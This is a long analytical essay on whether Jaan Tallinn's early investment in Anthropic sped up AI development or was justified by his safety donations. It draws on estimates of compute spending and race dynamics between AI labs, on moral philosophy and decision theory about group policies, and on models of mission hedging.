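Anthropic's Series A was small compared with the industry's spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The $124 million Anthropic raised is about 0.02 per cent of that, or some 90 minutes of a year's spending. It equals about 65 minutes of the world's spending on AI infrastructure, which Tallinn puts at about $1 trillion a year.

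But Anthropic received the money in 2021, when frontier AI development cost much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending about $6 billion a year on compute in mid-2024. Projecting back three years at the growth rate of 2.2 times a year gives about $560 million a year for mid-2021. The Series A was 22 per cent of that, or 80 days of OpenAI's spending. The projection may well be too high, because OpenAI was then relying heavily on Microsoft's $1 billion investment from 2019. If so, the Series A was a larger share.

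The money Anthropic had in 2021 was also enough to train a frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. According to Epoch AI, a developer can now rent enough chips for 10²⁴ operations for at most tens of millions of dollars. Chips were weaker in 2021, but even if each operation cost several times as much, Anthropic could have trained a model of GPT-3's size and had most of its money left.

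The 2021 comparison is the right one for an investment made that year, because the company spent the money on the people, chips and experiments of the time. Critics also allege that early investment helped start the current spending boom, which the 2026 comparison ignores. The four technology companies are spending $725 billion because language models turned out to be valuable, and they learned this partly from products that early investors had paid for. If the critics are right, the size of the boom can't show that the early money was unimportant.

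The 80-day figure overstates the effect for other reasons too. Google and DeepMind were also spending heavily, so the Series A was a smaller share of the whole field's budget than of OpenAI's. Anthropic spread the money over many months. By the formula above, permanently increasing a leading company's compute by 22 per cent would bring each of its milestones forward by only about three months. That is a generous upper limit on the direct effect of the entire round, of which Tallinn supplied a part. He has good reason to deny that AI would have come much later without his money, as long as the money affected timing only through Anthropic's own compute.

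### One company's progress and the field's

The leading company determines when a capability first appears. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability in January 2030 and its closest competitor would reach it in March. Delaying the leader by six months would delay the capability by only two months, and delaying a company in third place would not delay the capability at all.

Tallinn told Manifold that the leading companies are never very far apart, because people and ideas move between them. One company having less money therefore matters less, since another can soon do the same work. But a discovery at one company also soon speeds up the others, so a well-funded company in third place can still advance the frontier if the leaders learn from it.

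Companies also react to what their competitors might do. The best evidence that Anthropic sped up the field involves a product it had not released. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and kept it back for safety research. In mid-November, rumours of the project reached OpenAI, according to a June 2026 Reuters report reprinted by Inside Retail. Sam Altman told his staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Its managers had earlier considered launching an assistant with its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

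Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, from early 2023, is broadly consistent with this. It reported that some OpenAI executives feared competitors would upstage them with chatbots before GPT-4 came out. The executives also wanted user feedback to improve the new model, so they might have released something early even without a rumour. The article refers to rival companies in general, not Anthropic in particular.

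If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until March, competition brought ChatGPT forward by up to four months. It did not speed up the training of GPT-4, which was nearly ready. But ChatGPT set off the surge of investment in AI, and if everything that followed moved forward with it, later models also arrived up to four months earlier. That is far more than the 19 days estimated from Tallinn's money, but it assumes that nobody else would have started the boom in the meantime, and Google had already built a chatbot that it had not made widely available.

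The effect also had little to do with how much money Anthropic had, since a poorer Anthropic with a working chatbot would probably have alarmed OpenAI almost as much. The episode therefore counts mainly against the people Anthropic would not have existed without, who may or may not include its lead investor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to react to each other. In late 2024, after OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, Amodei moved researchers onto them. A year later, after a powerful update to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, has described the rivalry as "all-out war". But copying a competitor's project may take people away from other work, so it does not always speed up the whole field.

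### Less time at the end

Tallinn has called Anthropic's founding "proliferation", which also suggests a harm that does not require AI to arrive any sooner. He has said that competitors ruined Hassabis's plan to use DeepMind's lead to work on safety. If DeepMind is two years ahead of everyone else when it comes close to building a dangerous system, it can stop for up to two years to make the system safe and still finish first. If a competitor then appears that is only three months behind, the dangerous system becomes possible on the same date, but DeepMind can stop for only three months.

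By this reasoning, an added competitor does harm only if it gets closer to the leader than any other competitor. OpenAI, founded in 2015, may have made Hassabis's plan unworkable before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's founders weakened OpenAI when they left in 2020 and 2021, which may have lengthened DeepMind's lead for a while. Anthropic did more damage to the plan once it had caught up.

Competition has also affected Anthropic's own promises. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more capable models to specific safety measures. Version 3, in force since February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its caution therefore depends partly on how far ahead it is, and each new competitor makes a significant lead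 less likely.

### Whether the alternative was worse

Defenders of Anthropic reply that its people and money would have gone to firms that care less about safety. This is plausible for the founders, who already worked at OpenAI. Had they stayed, OpenAI would have had a stronger team and perhaps a longer lead. But OpenAI replaced them and kept going, so the split produced two companies training frontier models instead of one. A critic of Anthropic argued in 2025 that the founders had already sped up AI by years while at OpenAI, and that they should have opposed further scaling instead of continuing it elsewhere. On that view, the best alternative was for the founders to use their reputations to slow the field down, and comparing Anthropic with a stronger OpenAI leaves this out. It is unclear whether they would ever have done so, since they still wanted to build advanced AI.

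The claim about money is less convincing. In an online discussion of Anthropic's fundraising, a participant sympathetic to the company guessed that venture capital would otherwise have gone to start-ups that did not care about safety, and Google's money to Google's own projects. But the participant accepted that a typical start-up of that kind might have advanced AI less than Anthropic did. Inflection and Adept fit that description. If such a start-up fails, it may do less harm than a successful company that cares about safety.

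Another defence is that who builds AI matters more than slowing it down. If everybody who worries about the danger refuses to take part, people who don't worry will carry on the work, and AI will arrive perhaps a few weeks later. This defence is strong if the delay would be as small as 19 days. It is weaker if an extra competitor brings AI forward by months, or if the last few months before a dangerous system are much more useful to safety researchers than the same number of months in 2021.

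A careful competitor might also lead others to raise their standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". OpenAI and DeepMind published safety policies soon after Anthropic did. But the British government had asked leading companies to set out such policies for its AI Safety Summit, so OpenAI and DeepMind may have been responding to that request. Critics objected that the policies were too weak and helped companies put off binding regulation. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 is a clearer test, and it counts against the argument, because OpenAI responded to the unreleased chatbot by rushing out its own.

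Tallinn sees more promise in the delay of Mythos in 2026. Only weeks afterward, he told Manifold he hoped that once one company started holding back its best model, the pressure on the others might ease. This is more plausible when the company holding back is already in the lead, because its competitors then have less reason to fear that someone else is about to overtake them.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

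Capability trends cannot show which side is right. METR's uncertainty range for a single model spans about two years of progress at the old rate, so an effect of a few weeks or even months would not be detectable. Better evidence would come from companies' decisions and the reasons they gave at the time.

If new competitors speed up the field, internal records at OpenAI and Google should show managers starting training runs sooner, asking for larger budgets or cutting back on safety tests because of what Anthropic was doing. Changes to training would be the strongest evidence. If the records show only that the companies released existing models earlier, Anthropic mainly affected when the public could use them. It would have affected AI capabilities only through the investment that followed those releases.

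The argument about less careful firms depends on what Anthropic's early staff would have done otherwise. Researchers could compare them with people who turned down offers from Anthropic in the same period. The share who went to build models at OpenAI or Google would suggest how much of Anthropic's talent would otherwise have gone to competitors.

The most useful cases for the claim about standards are those in which a competitor copied one of Anthropic's precautions without government pressure and kept to it when it delayed a profitable product. A company gives up little by publishing a policy, and it may delay a model because its own tests went badly, whatever Anthropic has done. Messages in which a competitor's managers gave Anthropic's example as their reason for waiting would be much stronger evidence.

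## Judging the policy of a group instead of one investor's act

In 2025, Tallinn wrote that his critics' policy-level objection was fair "from the FDT perspective" and pointed to Dai's refusal to invest in Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, or functional decision theory.

Dai answered that he did not endorse applying the theory here. Tallinn apologised for misdescribing him and explained that he uses the term casually to mean "instead of individual acts, try to think about policies" and then ask how a policy would apply to everyone in his reference class. He thought he and Dai were plausibly in the same reference class. He also wrote that his invest-and-donate policy was correlated with the policies of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute.

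A person can agree that investors should think about policies and still doubt that Tallinn's decision had any bearing on Dai's. The advice to think about policies is much older than FDT, and one of Tallinn's critics applied it without any theory. The critic thought people worried about AI should have coordinated in 2021 to stop another company aiming at general AI from starting. The critic admitted that this would have antagonised Anthropic's founders and that the worried investors would have lost influence and profits.

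### "What if everyone did that?"

One way to challenge Tallinn is to ask what would happen if every worried investor did the same. Glover, in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 paper on making no difference, rejects this test. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if scientists took such jobs only when someone equally able would otherwise have taken them, the weapons would be no worse than if they had all refused. Lyons argued that the description should include everything that affects the outcome, in which case "what if everyone did that?" always has the same answer as "what will happen if I do it?"

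A defender of the test could rule out descriptions that mention other people's behaviour. Glover replies that following the test would then sometimes be disastrous. A state in a nuclear stand-off might disarm alone, because it would be best if every state disarmed, and then be annihilated.

Lyons's argument does not excuse an investor who would probably be replaced by another worried investor. One refusal would then change nothing, but if worried investors generally refused, the company would be short of money. A full description of the investor's act has to include who would invest instead.

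Glover is less forgiving when an act makes a very small difference instead of none. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers all go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that we should count each tiny harm as a fraction of a noticeable one, not as zero. An investor therefore cannot excuse the money he really adds by saying the extra risk to each person is too small to matter. The principle does not apply to money that others would have supplied anyway.

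Glover also considers fairness. If eight men push a car uphill and one stops, the others have to push harder and can fairly complain. A person who stays at home on election day because his party will win anyway makes nobody else's vote harder to cast, so Glover sees no unfairness. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, objects that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad even when it adds to nobody's burden. On either view, the complaint arises only if other people are doing their part. If nine worried investors refused to buy shares and the tenth bought them, he would be profiting from the others' restraint. Nobody had organised such restraint in 2021, so Tallinn did not take advantage of it.

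Immanuel Kant's version of the test concerns the maxim, or principle, on which a person acts. The London Review of Books' *On What Matters* says that we should act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will to be a universal law. Tallinn's maxim might be to buy shares in dangerous companies to keep out indifferent investors, and to give the profits to AI safety. If every investor adopted it, no indifferent investors would be left to keep out, and part of the reason for buying the shares would disappear, but that reason would remain if only worried investors adopted it. So Kant's test also depends on how we describe the act and who we imagine doing it.

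Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) defends rule consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the best expected consequences if about 90 per cent of each new generation accepted it, counting the burden of teaching it. "Do not fund work that you believe could kill everyone" is an easy rule to teach, but it restrains only people who believe in the danger. Tallinn has observed that venture capitalists tend to deny the danger because they are used to assuming that start-ups do good. Even with 90 per cent acceptance, the rule might therefore leave AI companies with plenty of willing investors. A rule that also bound people who deny the danger would restrict funding much more, but people would first have to agree on which work is dangerous.

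Hooker's code also includes a rule that people should prevent disasters, even if that means breaking another rule. An investor could appeal to this if he expected his shares to help avert a catastrophe. Tallinn makes the weaker claim that the world would not obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

### What investors do together

Derek Parfit tried to take the group into account when judging each person's act. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither killer made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral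 Mathematics* that Parfit relies mainly on our intuitions about such cases, where the acts together are more than enough to cause the harm.

Parfit then had to explain who belongs to the group. The victim would have lived if the two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the murderers. Parfit therefore defined the group as the smallest one for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently.

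By this definition, the worried investors together funded Anthropic's Series A only if the company would have gone short had all of them declined. If venture firms would have supplied the whole sum, the company's funding did not depend on the worried investors even as a group, and Parfit's principle gives no reason to condemn them. Members of the group need not think alike. An investor who had never heard of AI risk would belong to it if the company could not have replaced both his money and the others'.

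Parfit also warned against judging people by their share of a total. Suppose four people are about to save a hundred trapped miners and need no help. A fifth could join them or save ten other people somewhere else. If he joins, his share of the rescue is twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the four would have saved all the miners without him, so his joining saves no one extra and the ten others die. Likewise, an investor should not take credit for a share of Anthropic's safety research if the company would have done it without him.

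Four years later, in an unfinished draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups. He now thought it was enough to consider what each person could expect his own act to cause. If the two killers did not know about each other, each did wrong by trying to kill. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. Parfit also argued that we can't say who belongs to a group until we know which acts had real effects. He thought we should judge an act by the effect of one more such act, rather than the average effect, when the two differ.

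He still thought it could be useful to imagine the group. A driver in Los Angeles who does not repair his exhaust purifier harms each neighbour so little that he may feel no guilt. It may help him to remember that he is one of many drivers who together make their neighbours' lives worse and may even kill some of them. The same reminder could help an investor who finds a few million dollars trivial beside a company's later billions.

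If Parfit's later view is right, a policy-level objection to an investor has to rest on what he could expect to cause, including what he could expect other investors to do because of him.

### Choosing for a copy of yourself

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offers a different reason to think about policies. It argues that your choice can settle what another person does even if it has no causal effect on them. The paper uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which you play against a twin who reasons exactly as you do, while you sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate.

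| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | Nothing for you, $1,001,000 for your twin |
| **You defect** | $1,001,000 for you, nothing for your twin | $1,000 each |

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. You can't affect your twin's choice, and whatever your twin does, you get $1,000 more by defecting, so you defect. Your twin reasons the same way, and you each get $1,000.

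FDT recommends cooperating. Since you both follow the same decision procedure, you will both do whatever it recommends, and the outcomes in which you act differently cannot happen. The real choice is between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each. If *V* is the value of the outcome and "do" means setting something while leaving alone everything that does not depend on it, the two theories choose the act *a* that gives the highest value of these expressions:

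- CDT: E[*V* | do(my act = *a*)]
- FDT: E[*V* | do(the output of my decision procedure = *a*)]

In CDT's calculation, your twin's choice stays fixed when yours changes. In FDT's, both change together.

Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument, which he called "superrationality", in *Scientific American* in 1983. He argued that if all the players are rational and know that the others are too, they should all reach the same answer, so each should choose as if choosing for everyone. He tested the idea by writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with that choice counting against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing.

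Hofstadter had picked twenty bright people who he hoped would see the argument, but only six cooperated. They won $15 each, and the fourteen who defected won $43 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have won $57. One-off choices by twenty people do not prove much, but they suggest that people can be alike in many ways and still choose differently.

FDT's reasoning can matter even when two people are not exact copies. Suppose there is a chance *p* that you and the other player share a decision procedure and so make the same choice, and that otherwise your choices are independent. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, you should cooperate if *p* is more than one in a thousand, because cooperating gains you nearly $1 million if you share a procedure and loses you only $1,000 if you do not. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the minimum *p* is between a third and a half, depending on how likely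 an independent player is to cooperate. Whether a weak link between people's choices matters therefore depends on how much they would gain by acting together and how much one person would lose by acting alone.

### Ten backers and one round

An invented example shows how much act-level and policy-level judgements of an investment can differ. All the numbers are assumptions except the $124 million, which is the size of Anthropic's Series A.

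Ten like-minded backers each supply $12.4 million. If one refuses, outsiders have a 99 per cent chance of filling the gap, so the company's expected loss is 1 per cent of $12.4 million, or $0.124 million. If all ten refuse, outsiders have a 90 per cent chance of replacing the full $124 million, so the expected loss is 10 per cent of $124 million, or $12.4 million. That is $1.24 million per backer, ten times the expected loss when one backer refuses alone.

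Dividing the loss by ten makes it easier to compare with what one backer would give up by refusing. It does not mean that each backer caused a tenth of the loss. Inferring that would repeat the mistake in the miners' rescue example.

The result depends heavily on the chance that outsiders would replace the whole group:

| Chance that outsiders replace all ten | Expected loss to the company | Loss per backer | Multiple of the act-level figure |
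|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1.24 million | $0.124 million | 1 |
| 95% | $6.2 million | $0.62 million | 5 |
| 90% | $12.4 million | $1.24 million | 10 |
| 50% | $62 million | $6.2 million | 50 |

If outside capital is so plentiful that the chance is 99 per cent, the policy-level judgement is no harsher than the act-level one. Tallinn believes that in most of the alternative worlds venture capital funds Anthropic from the start. If so, outsiders would have replaced the whole group and the policy charge is weak too, which means he needed to concede less the more confident he is about the venture capital.

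In 2021, however, most venture firms reportedly turned Anthropic down, and worried investors supplied most of its early money. If Forbes's estimate of Tallinn's investment is right and all of FTX's money went into the Series B, he and FTX together supplied about $560 million of the $704 million in the first two rounds. To replace that money, the other investors would have had to add nearly four times what they did put in, which suggests that the chance of their doing so was well below 90 per cent. By Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, Tallinn and FTX could have stayed out without leaving a noticeable gap.

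The policy-level judgement adds less when each backer's money is hard to replace. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that outsiders would replace one backer and a 25 per cent chance that they would replace all ten. The expected loss is then $6.2 million for a single refusal and $9.3 million per backer for a joint one, only 50 per cent more. The two judgements differ most when a single investment looks almost harmless.

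We can extend the original example to smaller groups by assuming that each additional refusal raises the chance that the gap stays open by one percentage point. If *m* backers refuse, the expected loss is

0.01*m* × $12.4*m* million = $0.124*m*² million.

The first refusal costs the company $0.124 million, but the tenth costs it a further $2.36 million, because it widens the gap and makes outsiders less likely to fill any of it. On Parfit's later view, a backer would ask how much her own refusal adds to the company's loss. It adds $0.124 million if she is certain that the other nine will invest, but an average of $1.24 million, which is the policy-level figure, if she thinks each of them is as likely to refuse as to invest. She can therefore reach that figure without FDT, just by being unsure what the others will do.

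### The group's donations and conflicts of interest

These figures leave out any donations the ten backers would have made from their profits. If they would have donated those profits to AI safety, safety groups lose ten donors when the backers jointly refuse to invest, so a policy-level judgement has to count the group's donations as well as its investment.

Judging the group's policy instead of one backer's act can increase the estimated harm of investing more than the estimated good of the donations. Suppose that ten backers would each later give the same amount to safety groups, that these groups have no other donors, and that the good they do rises with the square root of their budget because they fund the best projects first. If one backer refuses to invest, the groups lose 10 per cent of their money and about 5 per cent of the good they do. If all ten refuse, the groups lose all of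 both, or 10 per cent per backer. The policy-level figure for donations is therefore about twice the act-level one, while the figure for the company's losses is ten times as large. In this example, moving to the policy level strengthens the case for refusal, but the group should still invest if its donations do enough good.

Influence can also grow with the size of the group. At PitchBook's valuation, the Series A investors bought about 27 per cent of Anthropic. A single small investor has little power over founders who can find another, but ten who agreed on terms and held voting shares could have asked for a lot. Tallinn and the others do not seem to have bargained as a group, so this supports a policy they could have followed rather than the one they did.

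Conflicts of interest become more serious when a whole group has them. If one of ten well-known critics of AI companies owns shares in Anthropic, a legislator can ask the other nine about a proposed law. If all ten own shares, every critic she could ask has a financial stake in the law. The ten also can't correct each other's bias by comparing opinions, because their shares bias them all in the same direction.

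If many donors held Anthropic shares, their donations would also fall together. A law or an accident that halved the share price would halve the value of every donor's holding, perhaps when safety groups most needed money. A single donor's holding adds little to this risk, because other donors can make up for his losses. An investor who considers only his own case will therefore underestimate this risk.

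### How alike the investors are

Dai disagreed with Tallinn mainly about the reference class. He was unsure how to apply FDT to people at all, and his best guess was that there is very little "logical correlation" between them, meaning that one person's conclusion does little to determine another's. If so, FDT gives people much the same advice as CDT, and ordinary game theory works well enough. He was also unconvinced by attempts to derive human moral intuitions from FDT, so he preferred to rely on the intuitions themselves.

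When Tallinn suggested that he and Dai shared a reference class, Dai replied that the right class for a typical human decision might be tiny. He was not sure anyone could work out the mathematics, but he suspected the class would contain "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". People do not follow clean decision theories. They differ in how much risk they like, how they spend and donate, which ethical ideas they take seriously, and what they think of AI safety and other people's intentions. Any of these differences could lead one person to invest and another to refuse.

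The events of 2021 support Dai. He and Tallinn both worried about extinction and had the chance to invest in the same company at about the same time, but only Tallinn invested. Tallinn can answer that Moskovitz and others also invested, but that correlation may not be the kind FDT requires. Two investors may make the same choice because they have the same friends or advisers. One critic wrote that Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest. If Tallinn had rejected the same kind of advice, Moskovitz could still have followed it.

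Another participant objected that the class need not have a sharp edge and that a "continuous relaxation" of FDT could give partial weight to people who are partly alike. In the ten-backer example, suppose that each of the other nine has a 10 per cent chance of making the same choice as you because they share your decision procedure, and otherwise invests. If you refuse, 1.9 backers refuse on average, and the company's expected loss is about $0.55 million, or $0.29 million per refusal, which is a little over twice the act-level figure and less than a quarter of the figure for all ten. So a weak link strengthens the case for refusing, but not by much.

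A third person suggested that the class might grow as agents become better at simulating one another, until very powerful agents all cooperated. Dai agreed that powerful agents might adopt decision theories that are easy to reason about, and might then be able to infer each other's decisions from their own. But he pointed to the problem of "commitment races", in which an agent that suspects someone is simulating it may hurry to commit to a tough bargaining position before the simulation finishes. Human investors cannot simulate each other in nearly enough detail for simulation to help them cooperate.

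Someone else argued that FDT lets you influence only other people who believe in it. Imagine two worried investors, Ann and Bob, who are alike except that Ann has read about FDT. She was going to invest, but the theory persuades her to refuse. Bob still invests, as Ann would have done without the theory. On this argument, her refusal doesn't influence his choice because she refuses for a reason he doesn't share. The same person allowed for exceptions involving complicated simulations or commitments to trade without communicating, but neither seems relevant to a funding round.

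Tallinn's casual version partly avoids this objection, because Bob might think about policies without having heard of FDT. He might be a Kantian, or his mother might have often asked him, "What if everybody did that?" But then the class includes only people who would refuse because of that kind of reasoning. Tallinn himself thinks about policies and still invested, and Dai refused for other reasons. It is hard to name anyone in 2021 whose decision would have changed with Tallinn's just because they reasoned alike.

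### Example, norms and agreements

Investors also affect each other in ordinary ways, by talking, setting examples and making agreements. Dai's objections do not apply to these effects, some of which could be large.

A lead investor's refusal, for example, may change what the others do. Suppose one of the ten backers is the lead and two others would refuse if he did. If he refused, three backers would refuse in total, and the company's expected loss would be $1.12 million, nine times the loss from a single refusal. He would also have to count the donations and influence that all three would give up. This is close to Parfit's point about the killers who agree to shoot, each of whom is responsible for making the other's shot more likely. Tallinn led the Series A, so an act-level judgement of his decision should include the people who joined because he did.

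Glover uses similar effects to answer the scientist who takes a weapons job because somebody else would take it otherwise. Accepting the job may lead colleagues who respect him to think better of such work, while refusing it on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science. If he takes the job, the candidate he displaces could not have the same effect, because a rejected applicant will probably just complain about the lack of jobs. The scientist could take the job and campaign against the research, but many people would think him a hypocrite.

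The effect depends on who refuses and whether anyone hears about it. Glover says that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, while most people attract little attention. Tallinn was well known among people concerned about AI, so a public refusal in 2021 might have influenced other investors.

Some of these effects can build on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, which lowers confidence further. If several respected investors refused to fund frontier AI companies, others might worry about their reputations and refuse too. Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. A spiral can also encourage investment. Once Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had invested in Anthropic, other people with the same worries had less reason to think investing was unacceptable.

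The investors may also agree about what would be best and still fail to achieve it. Parfit discusses this problem using a case from the philosopher Donald Regan, in which two people each choose between A and B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both have chosen A, neither can improve the outcome by switching alone. Parfit compares them to climbers on the lower of two peaks, who have to go down before they can reach the higher one.

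The ten backers could be in the same position. Suppose the donations and influence that investing makes possible for each backer do as much good as taking $1 million away from the company. A backer who refuses alone costs the company $0.124 million but gives up the equivalent of $1 million, so she makes things worse. If all ten refuse, the company loses $12.4 million and they give up the equivalent of $10 million, so things improve. Each should refuse only if she expects at least four others to refuse. All ten could therefore want a joint refusal and still invest, because none of them expects that many others to refuse.

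Parfit thought that people in Regan's case would usually manage to coordinate, because each would expect the other to aim for the best outcome. That works only if they know they agree on what is best. The worried investors of 2021 disagreed. Tallinn thought, with some hesitation, that Anthropic was probably worth supporting, and Dai thought it made extinction more likely. They would have had to settle that disagreement, or at least learn how many were on each side, before anyone could predict what the others would do.

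An open agreement would help each backer predict what the others will do. A backer who would be foolish to refuse alone could promise to refuse if at least four others did. She would risk nothing if too few people joined. The backers would have to talk to one another before the round closes and keep their word when the shares look cheap, but they would not have to reason alike, as FDT requires.

An agreement among people worried about AI cannot restrain investors who are not worried. This mattered less in 2021, when a handful of worried people supplied most of Anthropic's money. They could have met and agreed not to invest, and the company might have struggled to replace them. To have the same effect today, an agreement would have to include Amazon, Google and the large funds that invested in Anthropic's later private rounds, and most of those investors would first have to be convinced that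 AI is dangerous enough to worry about.

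## Giving the profits to AI safety

In 2025, Tallinn defended investing in AI mainly by pointing to what he can donate from the profits. Whether this defence succeeds depends on how much money reaches AI safety, how much good that money does, and how much harm the company does with the money it gained from his investment.

### When the donations outweigh the investment

An investor who puts a sum *I* into an AI company leaves it with an extra (1 − *d*) × *I*, where *d* is displacement. Let *h* be the harm done by each of those extra dollars, *D* the extra money the investor donates because he invested, and *b* the good done by each donated dollar. The investment does net good if

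*D* × *b* > (1 − *d*) × *I* × *h*.

In words, the extra donations times the good per dollar must exceed the company's extra money times the harm per dollar. *D* is the difference between what the investor donates and what he would have donated otherwise, so if he would have put the money in an index fund and given away the proceeds, those proceeds must be subtracted. Harms that do not depend on money, such as reassuring recruits, belong on the right-hand side, and any good he does by influencing the company belongs on the left.

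Tallinn's investment in Anthropic shows how a very high return affects the calculation. He put in about $60 million, and at the offering price his stake was worth $15.6 billion, or about 260 times as much, according to CzechCrunch. Suppose he eventually receives $12 billion, after taxes and a lower share price, and donates half of it. An index fund might have doubled his $60 million, leaving $120 million to donate, so *D* is $5.88 billion. If *d* is a half, his decision gave Anthropic an extra $30 million, and *D* is 196 times that amount. The investment therefore does net good unless each extra dollar Anthropic received did more than 196 times as much harm as a donated dollar does good.

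Suppose someone else puts $10 million into a start-up that fails, and gets $4 million back. If *d* is again one half, the start-up had an extra $5 million to spend. An index fund would have left the investor $15 million to donate, so *D* is minus $11 million. Safety groups lost money and an AI company gained some, so the investment did net harm unless the start-up itself did good. However, a failed company may not have done much harm either.

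In 2021 nobody knew which kind of company Anthropic would be. If an investor had a 5 per cent chance of donating 100 times his investment and a 95 per cent chance of losing everything, his expected donation was five times his investment, or three times after subtracting the doubled money he would have had from an index fund. With *d* at a half, the break-even ratio falls from 196 to six. He also can't assume the return of a successful company and the harm of an average one, because a company whose shares rise a hundredfold has probably done far more to advance AI than one that failed.

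Most of these terms are guesses. Forbes estimated the $60 million, and the share price is public, but the price at which Tallinn will sell, the fraction he will donate and *d* are all assumptions. *b* and *h* are the most uncertain.

We can roughly estimate *h* by pricing the time that safety groups lose. An extra $30 million might have brought Anthropic forward by about 19 days. If safety groups spend $200 million a year (an invented figure) and the only harm is that they lose 19 days of work, the cost is about $10 million, or 35 cents per extra dollar. If Anthropic would not have existed without Tallinn's money, and Anthropic brought the whole field forward by four months, the cost is $67 million, or $2.20 per extra dollar. Both figures are far below 196.

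A critic can object that the main harm is a greater chance of extinction, which lost research time does not capture. Suppose $1 billion of grants lowers that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Tallinn's extra donations would then lower it by about 0.6 points, and the critic would have to believe that the extra $30 million Tallinn invested raised it by more than that. This is a large effect to attribute to one investor, unless Anthropic would not have started without him.

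### Having more money when the problem is worse

So far *b* has been a single number, but a donated dollar may do more good in some futures than in others. Tallinn says his philanthropy is more needed if AI progresses faster. An investor who agrees might accept a lower average return in exchange for being richer if that happens. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran called this mission hedging and proposed it for the endowments of charitable foundations. Hauke Hillebrandt later extended the idea to other investors and causes, including AI.

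Hillebrandt explains this with the example of a foundation that has $1 million and wants to limit climate change. It can hold an ordinary portfolio or buy shares in fossil fuel companies, which do well if the world burns more fuel. He assumes that mild and severe warming are equally likely, and that climate projects do ten times as much good per dollar if warming is severe. He measures good in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

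| | Mild warming (1°C) | Severe warming (4°C) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs per $1,000 donated | 10 | 100 | |
| Return on fossil fuel shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| QALYs gained with those shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| Return on an ordinary portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| QALYs gained with that portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The foundation earns 30 per cent less on average with the fossil fuel shares but does 11 per cent more good. This result depends on climate projects doing ten times as much good per dollar under severe warming. If they did only twice as much, the hedge would produce 650 QALYs and the ordinary portfolio 750. With these returns, the hedge does more good than the ordinary portfolio only if a donated dollar does more than four times as much good under severe warming.

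Hillebrandt's argument requires an efficient market for the shares, so that another buyer would take them at almost the same price and the company gains nothing from the hedger's purchase. He warned that the strategy can backfire outside the stock market, for example when the investor provides seed funding to a start-up that might never have raised the money otherwise. His argument therefore supports buying listed shares much better than it supports leading a Series A, which matters a great deal for Anthropic's early investors.

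He also acknowledged that a hedge can fail in the worst futures. The value of climate projects might rise with the temperature up to a point, then fall once it is too late to do much. Similarly, an AI system could be so dangerous, or arrive so suddenly, that the investor has no time to sell his shares and spend the money.

### A model of hedging AI progress

In 2022 Michael Dickens tested the idea for AI. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* considers a donor who is about to sell some shares and can put the money into either a basket of AI-related shares or a standard diversified portfolio. The donor can borrow to buy more of either. Dickens asked where the next dollar invested would do more good, assuming that the value of a donated dollar rises in proportion to AI progress.

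The answer depends first on how unpredictable AI progress is. If everyone knew how fast AI would improve, there would be nothing to hedge. Dickens estimated this unpredictability using three proxies. The revenue of American industries varied by 18 to 20 per cent from year to year (measured by the standard deviation), scores on AI benchmarks by about 15 per cent, and forecasts of when general AI would arrive by 4 to 9 per cent. He therefore used a range of 4 to 20 per cent.

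It also depends on how closely the shares follow AI progress. Across industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns averaged 0.21. Shares in chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark scores, hardly higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Dickens thought a simple AI portfolio would have a correlation of at most 0.3, and treated 0.5 as roughly the limit for a carefully chosen one.

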